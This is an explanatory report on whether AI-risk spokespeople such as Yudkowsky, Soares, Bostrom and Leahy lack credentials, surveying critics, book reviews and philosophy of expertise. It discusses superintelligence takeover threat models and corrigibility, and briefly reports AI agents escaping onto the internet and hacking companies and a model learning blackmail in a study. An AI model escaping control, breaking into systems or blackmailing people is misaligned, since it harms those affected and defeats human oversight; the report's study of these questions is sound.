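# Credential and expertise challenges to AI risk spokespeople from outside academic machine learning

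## The people who warned about AI and the training they had

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently removes humanity's control over its future. Some of the best-known people warning about it have no degree, few peer-reviewed papers or no experience of building AI systems, and others came to the subject from philosophy. Critics have argued that their claims therefore deserve little or no weight, an argument this report calls a credential challenge. Credentials here are publicly checkable signs of competence: degrees, posts, peer-reviewed publications and experience of building AI systems. A spokesperson is anyone whom the public, journalists or politicians treat as representing the case that AI is dangerous, whether or not anyone appointed them.

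### The central claim

AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning systems that far exceed humans in almost every kind of thinking. Such a system would have great power to achieve its aims. Nobody yet knows how to give a system exactly the aims its makers intend, or how to confirm which aims it has. It might therefore pursue something incompatible with human survival, and people might be unable to stop it.

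People who warn of existential risk from AI differ widely in how sure they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for general readers, hold the strong view that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). A much weaker view, that the outcome is likely enough to deserve serious effort, also counts as a warning of existential risk. The two views rest on many of the same premises, but the strong one needs more of them to be true. In *Book Review*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, the reviewer is sympathetic to the general worry but found no satisfactory explanation of why a superintelligence with different goals would necessarily exterminate people.

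The strength of the claim matters because Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to act on it. They propose that an international authority monitor every cluster of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, that the law forbid publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques, and that states back a treaty on these terms with the threat of force. Anyone asked to support these measures has reason to ask what expertise Yudkowsky and Soares have.

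### The spokespeople

Yudkowsky, who grew up in Chicago, left school in eighth grade because of chronic health problems. He did not attend high school or college, and taught himself instead. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and he still works there as a research fellow. According to Transformer, he first set out to build a superhuman AI, hoping for the progress it could bring, and turned to the dangers when he realised how hard such a system could be to control.

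Yudkowsky has a small academic record that descriptions of him as a blogger leave out. He contributed two chapters to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008) and wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI with the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a 2014 Cambridge handbook. He also co-wrote papers for workshops of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society. One uses a theorem from mathematical logic to show how programs that can read each other's code could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Another, with Soares as first author, concerns "corrigibility", the property of an AI system that lets its operators correct it or switch it off. The label "AI researcher" can mislead in the opposite direction, because these works consist of argument and mathematics, and none reports training an AI system.

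Yudkowsky's influence is much larger than that record. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss his proposals for safe AI design in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard university textbook. Transformer also reports links between him and the companies he criticises. It says that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, read him avidly when young, and that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, their first major investor. So people with the usual credentials read him and took him seriously well before the general public had heard of him, though this doesn't make him right about superintelligence.

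Soares has a more conventional background. He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and economics at George Washington University and worked as a software engineer, including at Google, before joining MIRI in 2014. He is now its president. His technical papers there deal with questions such as how an idealised agent should make decisions, or how it should reason about mathematical statements it cannot yet prove. He has no doctorate and has not had a career in machine learning.

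Bostrom is a philosopher with a doctorate from the London School of Economics. He also studied physics and mathematical logic, and has a master's degree in computational neuroscience from King's College London. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, which he directed until it closed in 2024. His credentials are strong by ordinary academic standards, so critics who challenge them have to argue that they are in the wrong subject. Their complaint about Yudkowsky is a different one.

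Connor Leahy, a German-American researcher and entrepreneur, had the most direct experience of building the systems at issue. In 2019, while still a student, he built a setup in his dormitory room for training a model similar to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had at first declined to release in full. The next year he co-founded EleutherAI, a group that set out to reproduce the larger GPT-3 and make the result public. Its GPT-J-6B, released in June 2021, was then the world's largest open-source GPT-3-style model, and Leahy is a co-author of the paper on its successor, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B. From 2022 to 2026 he ran Conjecture, an AI safety company. He has built AI systems, though he has never held an academic post in machine learning.

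Three professors who share much of the worry have the credentials that critics say Yudkowsky and Soares lack. Geoffrey Hinton earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh in 1978, helped develop the methods behind modern neural networks, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal with a doctorate in computer science from McGill, shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun. Russell, Norvig's co-author, has a doctorate in computer science from Stanford and teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Hinton and Bengio became prominent in the public debate only in 2023, after changing their minds about how soon the danger might come. Russell had been warning for about a decade by then. None of the three shares Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, so their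 credentials support the general concern much more than the claim in the book's title.

### Machine learning, peer review and the blogs

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that gets programs to improve at a task by adjusting themselves to data. Most current systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on an enormous list of numbers, the weights. Training starts with weights that are more or less random. The program processes some examples, a formula (the loss, $L$) measures how bad its outputs are, and an algorithm then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

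$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights together, $\nabla L(w)$ for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ for the step size. Repeating this step many times produces a working model whose weights nobody wrote by hand. Engineers can look at any one weight, but they can't learn much about why the model behaves as it does by reading hundreds of billions of numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares build on this when they argue that developers cannot simply specify a system's goals or repair bad ones as they would fix a line of ordinary code.

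Machine learning researchers work on parts of that process. Some try a new network architecture, a better way to choose the data or a different loss, then train models with and without the change and compare their scores on a standard test. Others prove theorems about when training succeeds, or study trained models to learn what their weights do. In recent years AI systems have taken over much of the coding and some of the research. Still, years of this work give a person a feel for what training tends to produce and how often plausible ideas fail. Of the four spokespeople, only Leahy is known for this kind of work.

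Researchers publish their results mainly at conferences, which are as prestigious in this field as journals are in others. The organisers send each paper to several other researchers for peer review. These reviewers, who usually don't know who wrote the paper, judge whether it is new, clear and sound. The authors can reply to criticisms before a more senior reviewer recommends acceptance or rejection. The leading conferences accept roughly a quarter of submissions. Workshops attached to a conference have lower standards and accept more tentative work, so a workshop paper is weaker evidence of expertise. Reviewers for both rarely rerun experiments, so acceptance means that a few competent people found the work credible and worthwhile, but doesn't establish that the result is true.

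Much early writing on AI risk was not peer reviewed. In the 2000s the subject had no conference or journal of its own, and existing ones were poorly suited to essays about machines that did not exist, with no experiments and often no theorems. The writers also had little reason to adapt their work to these venues. University lecturers need peer-reviewed papers to get promoted, but MIRI was funded by donations and could publish reports on its own website. Yudkowsky also wanted to reach readers outside academia. From 2006 to 2009 he and the economist Robin Hanson were the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, a blog sponsored by the Future of Humanity Institute. In February 2009 he founded LessWrong, a community blog about rationality that has since hosted much of the discussion of AI risk. MIRI later collected more than 300 of his posts as an e-book.

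Blogging let authors publish an argument the day they finished it, at whatever length it needed, and critics could reply in the comments within hours. But the commenters were self-selected, many of them already sympathetic, and no editor could make an author answer the best objection before publishing. Outsiders had no easy way to find out whether specialists had checked a given argument.

### Chronology

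Yudkowsky's institute was founded in 2000, originally to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. For more than a decade, its work drew attention mostly from a small circle of readers and donors. These ideas reached a wider audience in 2014, when Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller. Drawing on Yudkowsky's work, Bostrom set out in detail the statistician I. J. Good's idea that a machine able to improve its own design might pass quickly from below human ability to far above it. Now that an Oxford professor had made the case for AI risk, academics began to attack it in earnest.

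The public warnings of 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, Russell and Leahy signed it. Yudkowsky did not, because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and said states should be willing to enforce it by airstrike. A reporter asked about his warning at a White House press briefing. In May, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks. At the end of that month hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

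MIRI changed course soon afterwards, writing in its 2024 strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Being a spokesperson had become a large part of the job. The main product of the new approach was Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which came out on 16 September 2025 to mixed reviews. MIRI reported that the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list.

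By 2026 the book and some of the spokespeople had reached the US Congress. In January Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a hearing and recommended it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists this among the book's successes, but it is weak evidence that the book changed anyone's mind in Washington, because Sherman had already given a speech about the dangers of superintelligence in 2007. In March Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was becoming US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a legal ban on developing superintelligence. ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, but does not give separate figures for the two groups.

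Politicians had more urgent reasons to listen that summer. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and, in July, began breaking into other companies' systems. Senator Bernie Sanders then called a private, bipartisan briefing on AI risk for senators on 16 September, a year to the day after the book appeared. The speakers were to be Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasting AI progress, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Yudkowsky, Soares, Bostrom and Leahy were not on the announced list.

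## What critics say about missing credentials

Critics who say that someone warning about AI lacks credentials may mean that the person has no degree, has published little, has never built an AI system, or trained in the wrong discipline. These criticisms rarely all apply to the same person.

Yudkowsky has no degree. Soares has a bachelor's degree in computer science, so the charge of lacking credentials fits him only if critics treat a doctorate as the minimum. The complaint about thin publication records concerns work rather than schooling, and a person can fix it without attending a university. Yudkowsky has published book chapters and workshop papers, so critics can fairly say he has published little, but not nothing. They can also say that he, Soares and Bostrom lack experience building AI systems, but this complaint doesn't apply to Leahy. The charge of coming from the wrong discipline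 applies to people with excellent qualifications in another subject, such as Bostrom in philosophy or the late Stephen Hawking in physics. That charge was in the background of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni's 2016 dispute with Bostrom about what AI researchers expect.

A critic who sincerely holds one of these standards has to apply it consistently. Someone who objects to Yudkowsky's missing degree should give Bostrom more credit, and someone who values experience building AI systems should give Leahy more. Hinton and Bengio meet all of the standards. If a critic raises a new objection each time a defender answers the last one, missing credentials probably weren't the real reason for rejecting the warning.

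### What follows from a missing credential

Critics also draw different conclusions. The boldest is that the warning is false:

1. Yudkowsky says that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.
2. Yudkowsky has no degree.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI would not kill everyone.

Both premises could be true and the conclusion still false. Giving Yudkowsky a doctorate would not change how dangerous AI is. The argument would be valid with the added premise that everything people without degrees say is false, but that premise can't be true, because when one of them says something will happen and another says it won't, one of them is right. Logicians call this mistake the ad hominem fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of a fact about the person making it that has no bearing on whether the claim is true. The argument has the same flaw if it cites missing papers, missing experience or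 a philosophy doctorate instead of a missing degree. Few critics write the argument out in full. More often they call someone a dropout or a blogger and leave readers to draw the conclusion.

People sometimes use the term "ad hominem" too freely. If a reviewer gives good reasons for thinking a book is wrong and adds that its author left school early, the remark is rude but doesn't weaken those reasons. It also isn't a fallacy to ask about a speaker when the speaker's word is the evidence, just as courts ask whether a witness stood close enough to see. Most people can't check a claim about neural networks themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust whoever is making it.

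That leads to a more modest conclusion, that the warning deserves less weight:

1. A listener who cannot check the reasons for a claim is relying on the speaker's judgement.
2. On the subject in question, people with the credential are right more often than people without it.
3. The speaker lacks the credential.
4. The listener knows nothing else about the speaker that makes up for the lack.
5. Therefore the listener should give this speaker's word less weight than the word of someone with the credential.

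This argument is reasonable if its premises are true, but critics usually don't state the second and fourth. The second is plausible when the question is whether a new training method will work. It is less obvious when the question is what a superintelligence would do, because nobody has built one. The fourth is false if, for example, the speaker has a good record of predictions or the respect of people who have the credential. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's tests for choosing between experts use this kind of evidence.

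Giving a warning less weight is also different from treating it as evidence of safety. Let $H$ be the claim that AI is dangerous and $A$ the event that a particular speaker asserts it. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(H\mid A)}{P(\neg H\mid A)} = \frac{P(A\mid H)}{P(A\mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the probability that the speaker gives the warning if it is true, divided by the probability that they give it if it is false. Suppose a listener initially thinks the danger is 10% likely, which is odds of 1 to 9. A specialist who is four times as likely to give the warning if it is true as if it is false moves the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. A speaker who is equally likely to give it either way has a ratio of 1, so the listener stays at 10%. A listener who gives Yudkowsky's word no weight should therefore return to their earlier estimate. They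 would have reason to go lower only if they believed he was more likely to give the warning if it is false than if it is true.

Some critics object mainly to how other people treat the speaker. They say that broadcasters shouldn't present the person as an expert, or that governments shouldn't take the person's advice:

1. To introduce someone as an expert is to tell an audience to give that person's word extra weight on the subject.
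2. This is fair only if there are good grounds for thinking the person unusually competent in it.
3. Without the credential, there are no such grounds.
4. Therefore nobody should introduce the person as an expert.

The third premise is the doubtful one here, and whether it holds depends on the subject. Yudkowsky has spent more than two decades on how to control a superintelligence, so he knows the arguments about it very well, but he has no comparable knowledge of how to train a neural network. A presenter who calls him an "AI expert" doesn't tell the audience which of these he is an expert in. Someone who agrees with him completely could still think "author" or "campaigner" a more honest description.

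To argue that he should be kept away from governments, critics would also have to assume that only experts should advise them. But legislators hear from company executives, campaigners and people who say a product has harmed them, and they need to know what kind of witness each one is.

### "They don't work in AI themselves"

In July 2017 Elon Musk called AI the biggest risk facing civilisation and said that governments should regulate it before it was too late. TechCrunch, a technology news site, asked the robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks whether he agreed. Brooks named Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees among those who thought AI an existential threat, and said they had in common that "they don't work in AI themselves". He said that people who did knew how hard it was to get anything to work well enough to sell. A blogger reposted part of the interview as *Rodney Brooks talking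 good sense about robots again*, and jokingly extended the argument from whom to believe to who should advise governments. The post proposed making Brooks the "Robot Regulatory Czar" and noted that he "actually builds robots".

Brooks made the same remark at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It was aimed at people such as Musk, according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. Musk was not a researcher, but the criticism fits him poorly because he had co-founded OpenAI and ran a company developing self-driving cars. It fits Russell even less well, since he co-wrote the standard textbook. He was already warning about AI in 2017, so outsiders were never the only ones worried.

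Brooks then answered the argument itself. When people see a person do something difficult, he said, they can usually infer that the person is competent at related things, but they mistakenly reason about machines the same way. In his example, people watched DeepMind's AlphaGo beat champions at the board game Go and concluded that it could do almost anything. This was a fair account of AlphaGo, which could only play Go. But the interviewer pointed out that Musk was worried about what AI would become, and Brooks replied by asking what behaviour a regulation would change now. That is a good question about policy, but it didn't address Musk's forecast, and AI systems have since become far more general than AlphaGo.

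Experience building robots is relevant to judging how quickly they will improve. But Tye Brady, chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, went beyond that expertise at the same MIT event when he said, "We will always be in charge of our technology." Axios reported no argument for this claim. Believing it because Brady builds robots would be a similar mistake to disbelieving Rees because he doesn't.

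In 2018 Martin Ford, a writer on automation, also remarked that some of the public figures warning about AI were not experts in it. He treated this as a reason to ask people who were. In his book of interviews from that year, *Architects of Intelligence*, Hinton, Russell, Brooks and others discuss the danger at length. Ford also interviewed Bostrom, a philosopher, so he evidently thought someone from outside the field could have something to say about it.

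### Reviews of the 2025 book

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought up Yudkowsky's schooling again. Mentioning it isn't always a criticism. In a profile of him, Time magazine says in the same sentence that he "did not attend high school or college" and that he is a founder of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers want.

Brendan Dixon, a software architect, comes closer to a credential challenge in *Fearing the Terminator, Missing the Obvious*, the first part of a book review published by Mind Matters in October 2025. He asks why anyone should pay attention to the book's authors, remarks that personality matters as much as technology in Silicon Valley, and says that Yudkowsky "never completed high school or college" but got money from Peter Thiel anyway. He then moves on from their backgrounds to summarise the book's argument, but leaves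 evaluating it to later parts of the review, starting with whether developers really grow modern AI systems instead of designing them.

Dixon also lists admirers of the book, including Fiona Hill, a former White House official, and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Neither has a background in AI, so if readers should discount Yudkowsky for his lack of training, they should discount these endorsements too.

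Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, refers to Yudkowsky "dropping out of high school to build superintelligence", but he never went to high school. The remark comes in passing near the end of a long review that is otherwise about Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. The reviewer objects that this assumes what they need to prove, since an economist can understand a market without directing it and a language model can predict text without wanting anything. The reviewer adds that markets and societies are too complex for even a superintelligence to predict reliably, so it could not steer them as it liked.

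Some of the reviewer's arguments are stronger than others. The reviewer claims that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans use traditional, understandable programming, but companies now train the models themselves to plan and carry out long tasks. Still, readers can examine all of these arguments without knowing where anyone went to school. The reviewer concludes that readers should doubt the authors' judgement because they dismiss alternatives so easily. This also criticizes the authors personally, but it is fairer than criticizing their credentials because the evidence is in the book.

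The most damaging of these reviews, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, hardly discusses the authors. The reviewer, who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, says that there is plenty to say about him as a person, but that none of it matters next to whether the book is right. The reviewer accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals could destroy humanity if it didn't specifically want people to live, but says the book also needs two assumptions that it barely defends: that nobody could build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no further goals, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The reviewer concludes that the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states", but still thinks that no company should build a superintelligence.

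### LeCun and Yudkowsky

In April 2023 Yudkowsky argued on Twitter with Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun could easily have attacked Yudkowsky's credentials, but he mostly didn't. He accused Yudkowsky of scaremongering that was already hurting people, and said that societies know how to control entities more capable than any individual through corporate law. Yudkowsky answered that corporations are a poor model for superintelligence. He said a company with more employees can do more things at once, but he wasn't sure that all of Meta's staff together could outdo the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of thinking.

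The complaint about scaremongering is about the warning's effects, which could be harmful even if the warning were true. The comparison with corporations does address the danger, but history counts against it. The East India Company raised armies and conquered much of India long before anyone had worked out how to restrain it.

LeCun did bring up credentials around the same time. He wrote that scientists have to learn how to avoid fooling themselves, and that they learn it by doing a doctorate, getting their research past an adviser and getting their papers through peer review. This is a sensible reason to expect trained scientists to be right more often, and so to give less weight to someone without the training. But people might learn the same habits elsewhere, and the habits might not work as well on questions no experiment has tested. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio all had this training, and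 they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### Motives, money and private lives

Six months later, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), LeCun accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, of fear-mongering and of lobbying for rules that would serve their own companies. All three had experience building AI. LeCun's complaint was that they had something to gain, which more degrees or papers would not address.

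Critics who challenge a speaker's credentials claim that he doesn't know enough, though he may be sincere. Others attack his motives, claiming that his interests have distorted his judgement or honesty, and this charge can be made even against an expert such as Hinton. In December 2025 the newsletter of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast critical of the AI industry, urged Senator Bernie Sanders to stop "taking cues from AI Doomers like Hinton and others with vested industry interests". Hinton had left Google more than two years earlier, so the accusation is hard to sustain without further evidence. Some supporters of AI safety have used the same tactic, attributing LeCun's views to his salary from Meta.

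A financial interest, like a missing degree, can be a reason to trust someone's word less, but it can't make their claim false. Some critics also raise allegations about the private lives of Yudkowsky and people around him. Even if true, these would have no bearing on whether anyone can control a superintelligence, and almost none on how well the accused understand AI.

### Introducing people as experts

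In 2026 the argument turned to who should be presented to the public as an expert. *The AI Doc*, a documentary released in March, includes interviews with Yudkowsky, Leahy, the heads of three AI companies and several critics of the industry. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt objected to the film's casting and argued that putting the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Yudkowsky, "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic", was not balance at all.

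He did write the Harry Potter story, but he has also written about AI since about 2000, and describing him by the story is meant to make him look ridiculous. A programme creates false balance when it presents a question as open although the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side. A critic who makes that charge has to show first that the evidence does, and a contrast between two people isn't enough. Another critic could contrast Hinton with a technology investor and make the opposite side look like amateurs.

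Weiss-Blatt says that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on speculation and are overconfident, but she doesn't work through their argument. The factual claims she checks come from other people in the film. When Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research says that an AI model learned to blackmail someone "on its own", for example, she replies that Anthropic's researchers went through hundreds of prompts to get that result. She also disputes Leahy's claim that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI, arguing that consumer, privacy and competition laws already cover AI. She reports that one interviewee's organisation received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute. Her best suggestion, which has little to do with credentials, is that viewers should know when an interviewee has called for airstrikes on data centres or a 20-year pause.

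Many of the people explaining AI risk to the public don't claim to be researchers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a campaign by some in AI safety to win over the public through sponsored social media posts and partnerships with influencers such as the author and YouTuber Hank Green. Ladish, who appeared in a widely watched video with Sanders, is part of the campaign. Someone who passes on specialists' findings needs to report them accurately but doesn't need to be a specialist. Problems arise when the audience mistakes that person for a specialist.

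Politicians are part of that audience. At a press conference on 25 March 2026 to introduce a bill halting the construction of data centres, Senator Bernie Sanders said that he was giving not only his own view but that of "people who know a lot more about this issue than I do", according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. A senator who relies this heavily on others ought to choose them carefully and describe them correctly.

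On 29 April Sanders held a public discussion at the Capitol about the existential threat from AI. Yudkowsky did not take part. According to Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, the speakers were Max Tegmark, a professor of physics at MIT; David Krueger, an assistant professor of AI at the University of Montreal; Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University; and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, from the senator's office, calls them "leading American and Chinese scientists". The headline of Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat from AI* (2026) calls them computer scientists, though Tegmark's chair is in physics and Xue works on governance.

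Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, played clips of the event a few days later in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026). When Sanders said that not all his viewers were AI scientists, Bender replied that arguably the panel weren't either. Later in the episode she said, "We need to stop calling these people scientists." As a statement about credentials, this is wrong about at least Krueger, whose job is AI research. A rule that only computer scientists may speak about AI would also exclude Bender, since she is a linguist.

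Bender's complaint was really about how the panellists reason. She made it after she and her co-host, Hanna, had criticised the standard tests of AI ability. Hanna said that high scores don't necessarily carry over to real work, and Bender said that the answers may have been in the training data. Both are real problems, and they also worry researchers who believe AI is dangerous. The podcast's guest, Nathalie Maréchal, had weaker grounds for asking how anyone could call Tegmark a scientist. He was plainly joking when he described a trip to the zoo with his small son as an experiment showing that the smartest species is not the one in the cages.

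The three also answer several of the panel's arguments. Maréchal says that comparing AI with nuclear weapons shifts responsibility from the people who build it to the machine, because nobody talks as if bombs made decisions. Bender adds that nuclear treaties limit governments' own weapons, while an AI treaty would have to control private companies. They are less careful with the facts. When Krueger said that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all of their code, Hanna called this "bullshit", although AI does now write most of their code.

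Bender also challenged Sanders's credentials. When he joked that he has trouble working his own television, she suggested he let someone else take the lead. Few senators could meet that standard on any technical subject, but Congress has to legislate on many of them, and it can at least hear from several kinds of people. Hanna recalled that the session on AI risk in Senator Chuck Schumer's 2023 series of AI forums for senators included staff from Yudkowsky's institute and Russell.

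## What a credential tells a layperson

When people have to rely on someone else's judgement, as most viewers of Sanders's panel did, facts about that person become evidence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives a simple case in *Experts* (2001). Someone on the street asserts a sophisticated mathematical proposition that a passer-by understands but has never thought about. The passer-by has much better reason to believe it if the speaker is a mathematics professor than if the speaker is a nine-year-old.

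The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that laypeople trust experts blindly because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman replied that people can lack the reasons for a claim and still have good reasons to think that the speaker has them. A credential can be a reason to think so, and how strong a reason it is depends on what else the listener knows.

### Real and reputed experts

Goldman defines an expert on a subject as someone who has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. The expert must also know a substantial amount, not merely more than others, and be able to use that knowledge to answer new questions correctly. A reputed expert is someone widely believed to meet this standard, whether or not they do. On this account, degrees and prizes are evidence of expertise but not part of its definition.

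The philosopher Thomas Grundmann, in another essay called *Experts*, objects that the definition lets in too many people. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can answer new questions correctly because a friend, a famous mathematician, immediately tells him anything he asks. Max is still not a mathematician, so Grundmann requires an expert to have more of the relevant evidence than most people and to reason better from it. By that standard, an influencer who accurately repeats what AI researchers say is not thereby an expert, even if everything they say is right.

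Both definitions are hard to apply to superintelligence, because nobody can yet check whose beliefs about it are true. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert", which covers anyone who knows the existing evidence and arguments thoroughly. Yudkowsky is an expert on AI risk in this weaker sense, but whether he is one in the stronger sense depends on whether his beliefs about it are true.

LeCun thinks Yudkowsky is badly wrong. He called fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", according to the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence looms over surging industry* (2023). But in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain. He and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about what such machines would do. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows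 how to design them not to want to take over. LeCun wrote in 2023 that they would want to take over only if people designed them to, and that people would obviously design them not to.

A layperson who hears two experts disagree has to decide which to believe without becoming an expert, which Goldman calls the novice/two-expert problem. He suggests comparing how they argue, how many other experts agree with each, how other experts rate them (including their credentials), any interests or biases they have, and how their past claims turned out.

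### How they argue

A layperson can sometimes follow an argument and see that it is right, but more often the argument depends on claims that only specialists can check, such as how a training method affects a model's goals. Goldman thinks the listener can still learn something from watching the debate, because a speaker who answers every objection probably knows more than one who leaves several unanswered. He adds that this is weak evidence, since a practised debater can sound better informed than a real expert.

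Zvi Mowshowitz's *Transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* (2023) reproduced LeCun and Yudkowsky's Twitter argument on LessWrong. Mowshowitz called LeCun's position "Obvious Nonsense" and accused him of arguing in bad faith. Several readers also thought Yudkowsky had done better, including one who disagreed with him about how suddenly AI might become superhuman. But Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, and the audience at a machine learning conference might have judged the exchange differently.

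One reader suggested that LeCun wasn't trying very hard, which is common when people think they outrank their opponent. If so, the exchange is much better evidence of his low opinion of Yudkowsky than of what he knows. Yudkowsky had also been answering objections like these for two decades, so he would probably have been the more fluent of the two even if he was wrong.

Grundmann gives debating performance almost no weight. He describes a 2019 German television discussion about whether nitrogen oxides from diesel cars harm people at levels below the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist who thought the danger exaggerated, was quick-witted and appealed to common sense, while the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann awkwardly cited numbers and studies. Both had the title of professor, and Köhler came across as slightly more convincing. Viewers who looked them up could have learned that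 only Wichmann did research on nitrogen oxides, and that the overwhelming majority of specialists agreed with him.

### Who agrees with them

Looking up LeCun's and Yudkowsky's credentials would not easily settle their dispute, since surveys of AI researchers have found wide disagreement about the danger. It can be difficult to find out even what a few famous people think. In 2023 LeCun told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that he thought neither Hinton nor Bengio believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the letter calling for a pause, and that Hinton had called the possibility "not inconceivable".

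Goldman warns against simply counting the people on each side. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. He proves this with Bayes' theorem. Let $A$ be the event that one person asserts a claim $H$, and $B$ the event that a second person asserts it too. Together they multiply the odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(A,B\mid H)}{P(A,B\mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(A\mid H)}{P(A\mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(B\mid A,H)}{P(B\mid A,\neg H)}$$

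The last fraction is what the second person adds. It is 1 if that person is as likely to go along with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, even if they go along only 80% of the time.

A listener who gives a claim a 10% chance of being true would raise that to 31% after hearing a specialist whose word multiplies the odds by four. A second specialist who is just as good and fully independent would raise it to 64%. A follower who always agrees with the first specialist would leave it at 31%. Someone who agrees with the first specialist 80% of the time when that specialist is right and 40% of the time when that specialist is wrong would raise it to 47%.

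Many of the people who agree with Yudkowsky are closer to the follower than to the independent specialist. Soares and others at MIRI learned much of the argument from him, and people who thought he was wrong had little reason to take a job there. Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky's work too, but he could still have judged it independently. As Goldman points out, someone who hears another person's reasons, looks hard for objections and then agrees adds evidence. Hinton and Bengio add more, because they made their careers elsewhere and changed their minds late.

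The sceptics also influence one another. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a conversation from 2023, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng introduces LeCun as a longtime friend before the two argue against the pause. Each had thought about the proposal at length, so neither was merely repeating the other, but their views are not independent. Machine learning researchers who dismiss the danger because their colleagues do, without having looked at the arguments, add as little evidence as uncritical readers of LessWrong. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio worked on neural networks together for years, so their current disagreement is more informative than their agreement would be.

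### What the credential certifies

LeCun has by far the better credentials. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, in which established experts certify that a trainee has mastered their methods and knows what they regard as the basic facts. A degree is therefore worth only as much as the knowledge of the people who award it. Laypeople can sometimes confirm that knowledge by its results, as when engineers land a spacecraft on the moon, and can then reasonably place some trust in the engineers' students.

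Machine learning has many visible successes, so a doctorate in it is good evidence that someone understands how to build AI systems. It is weaker evidence that they know how to control a superintelligence, because nobody has done that and no professor could have taught it. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) similarly holds that an expert on a subject may lack authority on a particular question within it, because authority depends on how well founded their belief about that question is.

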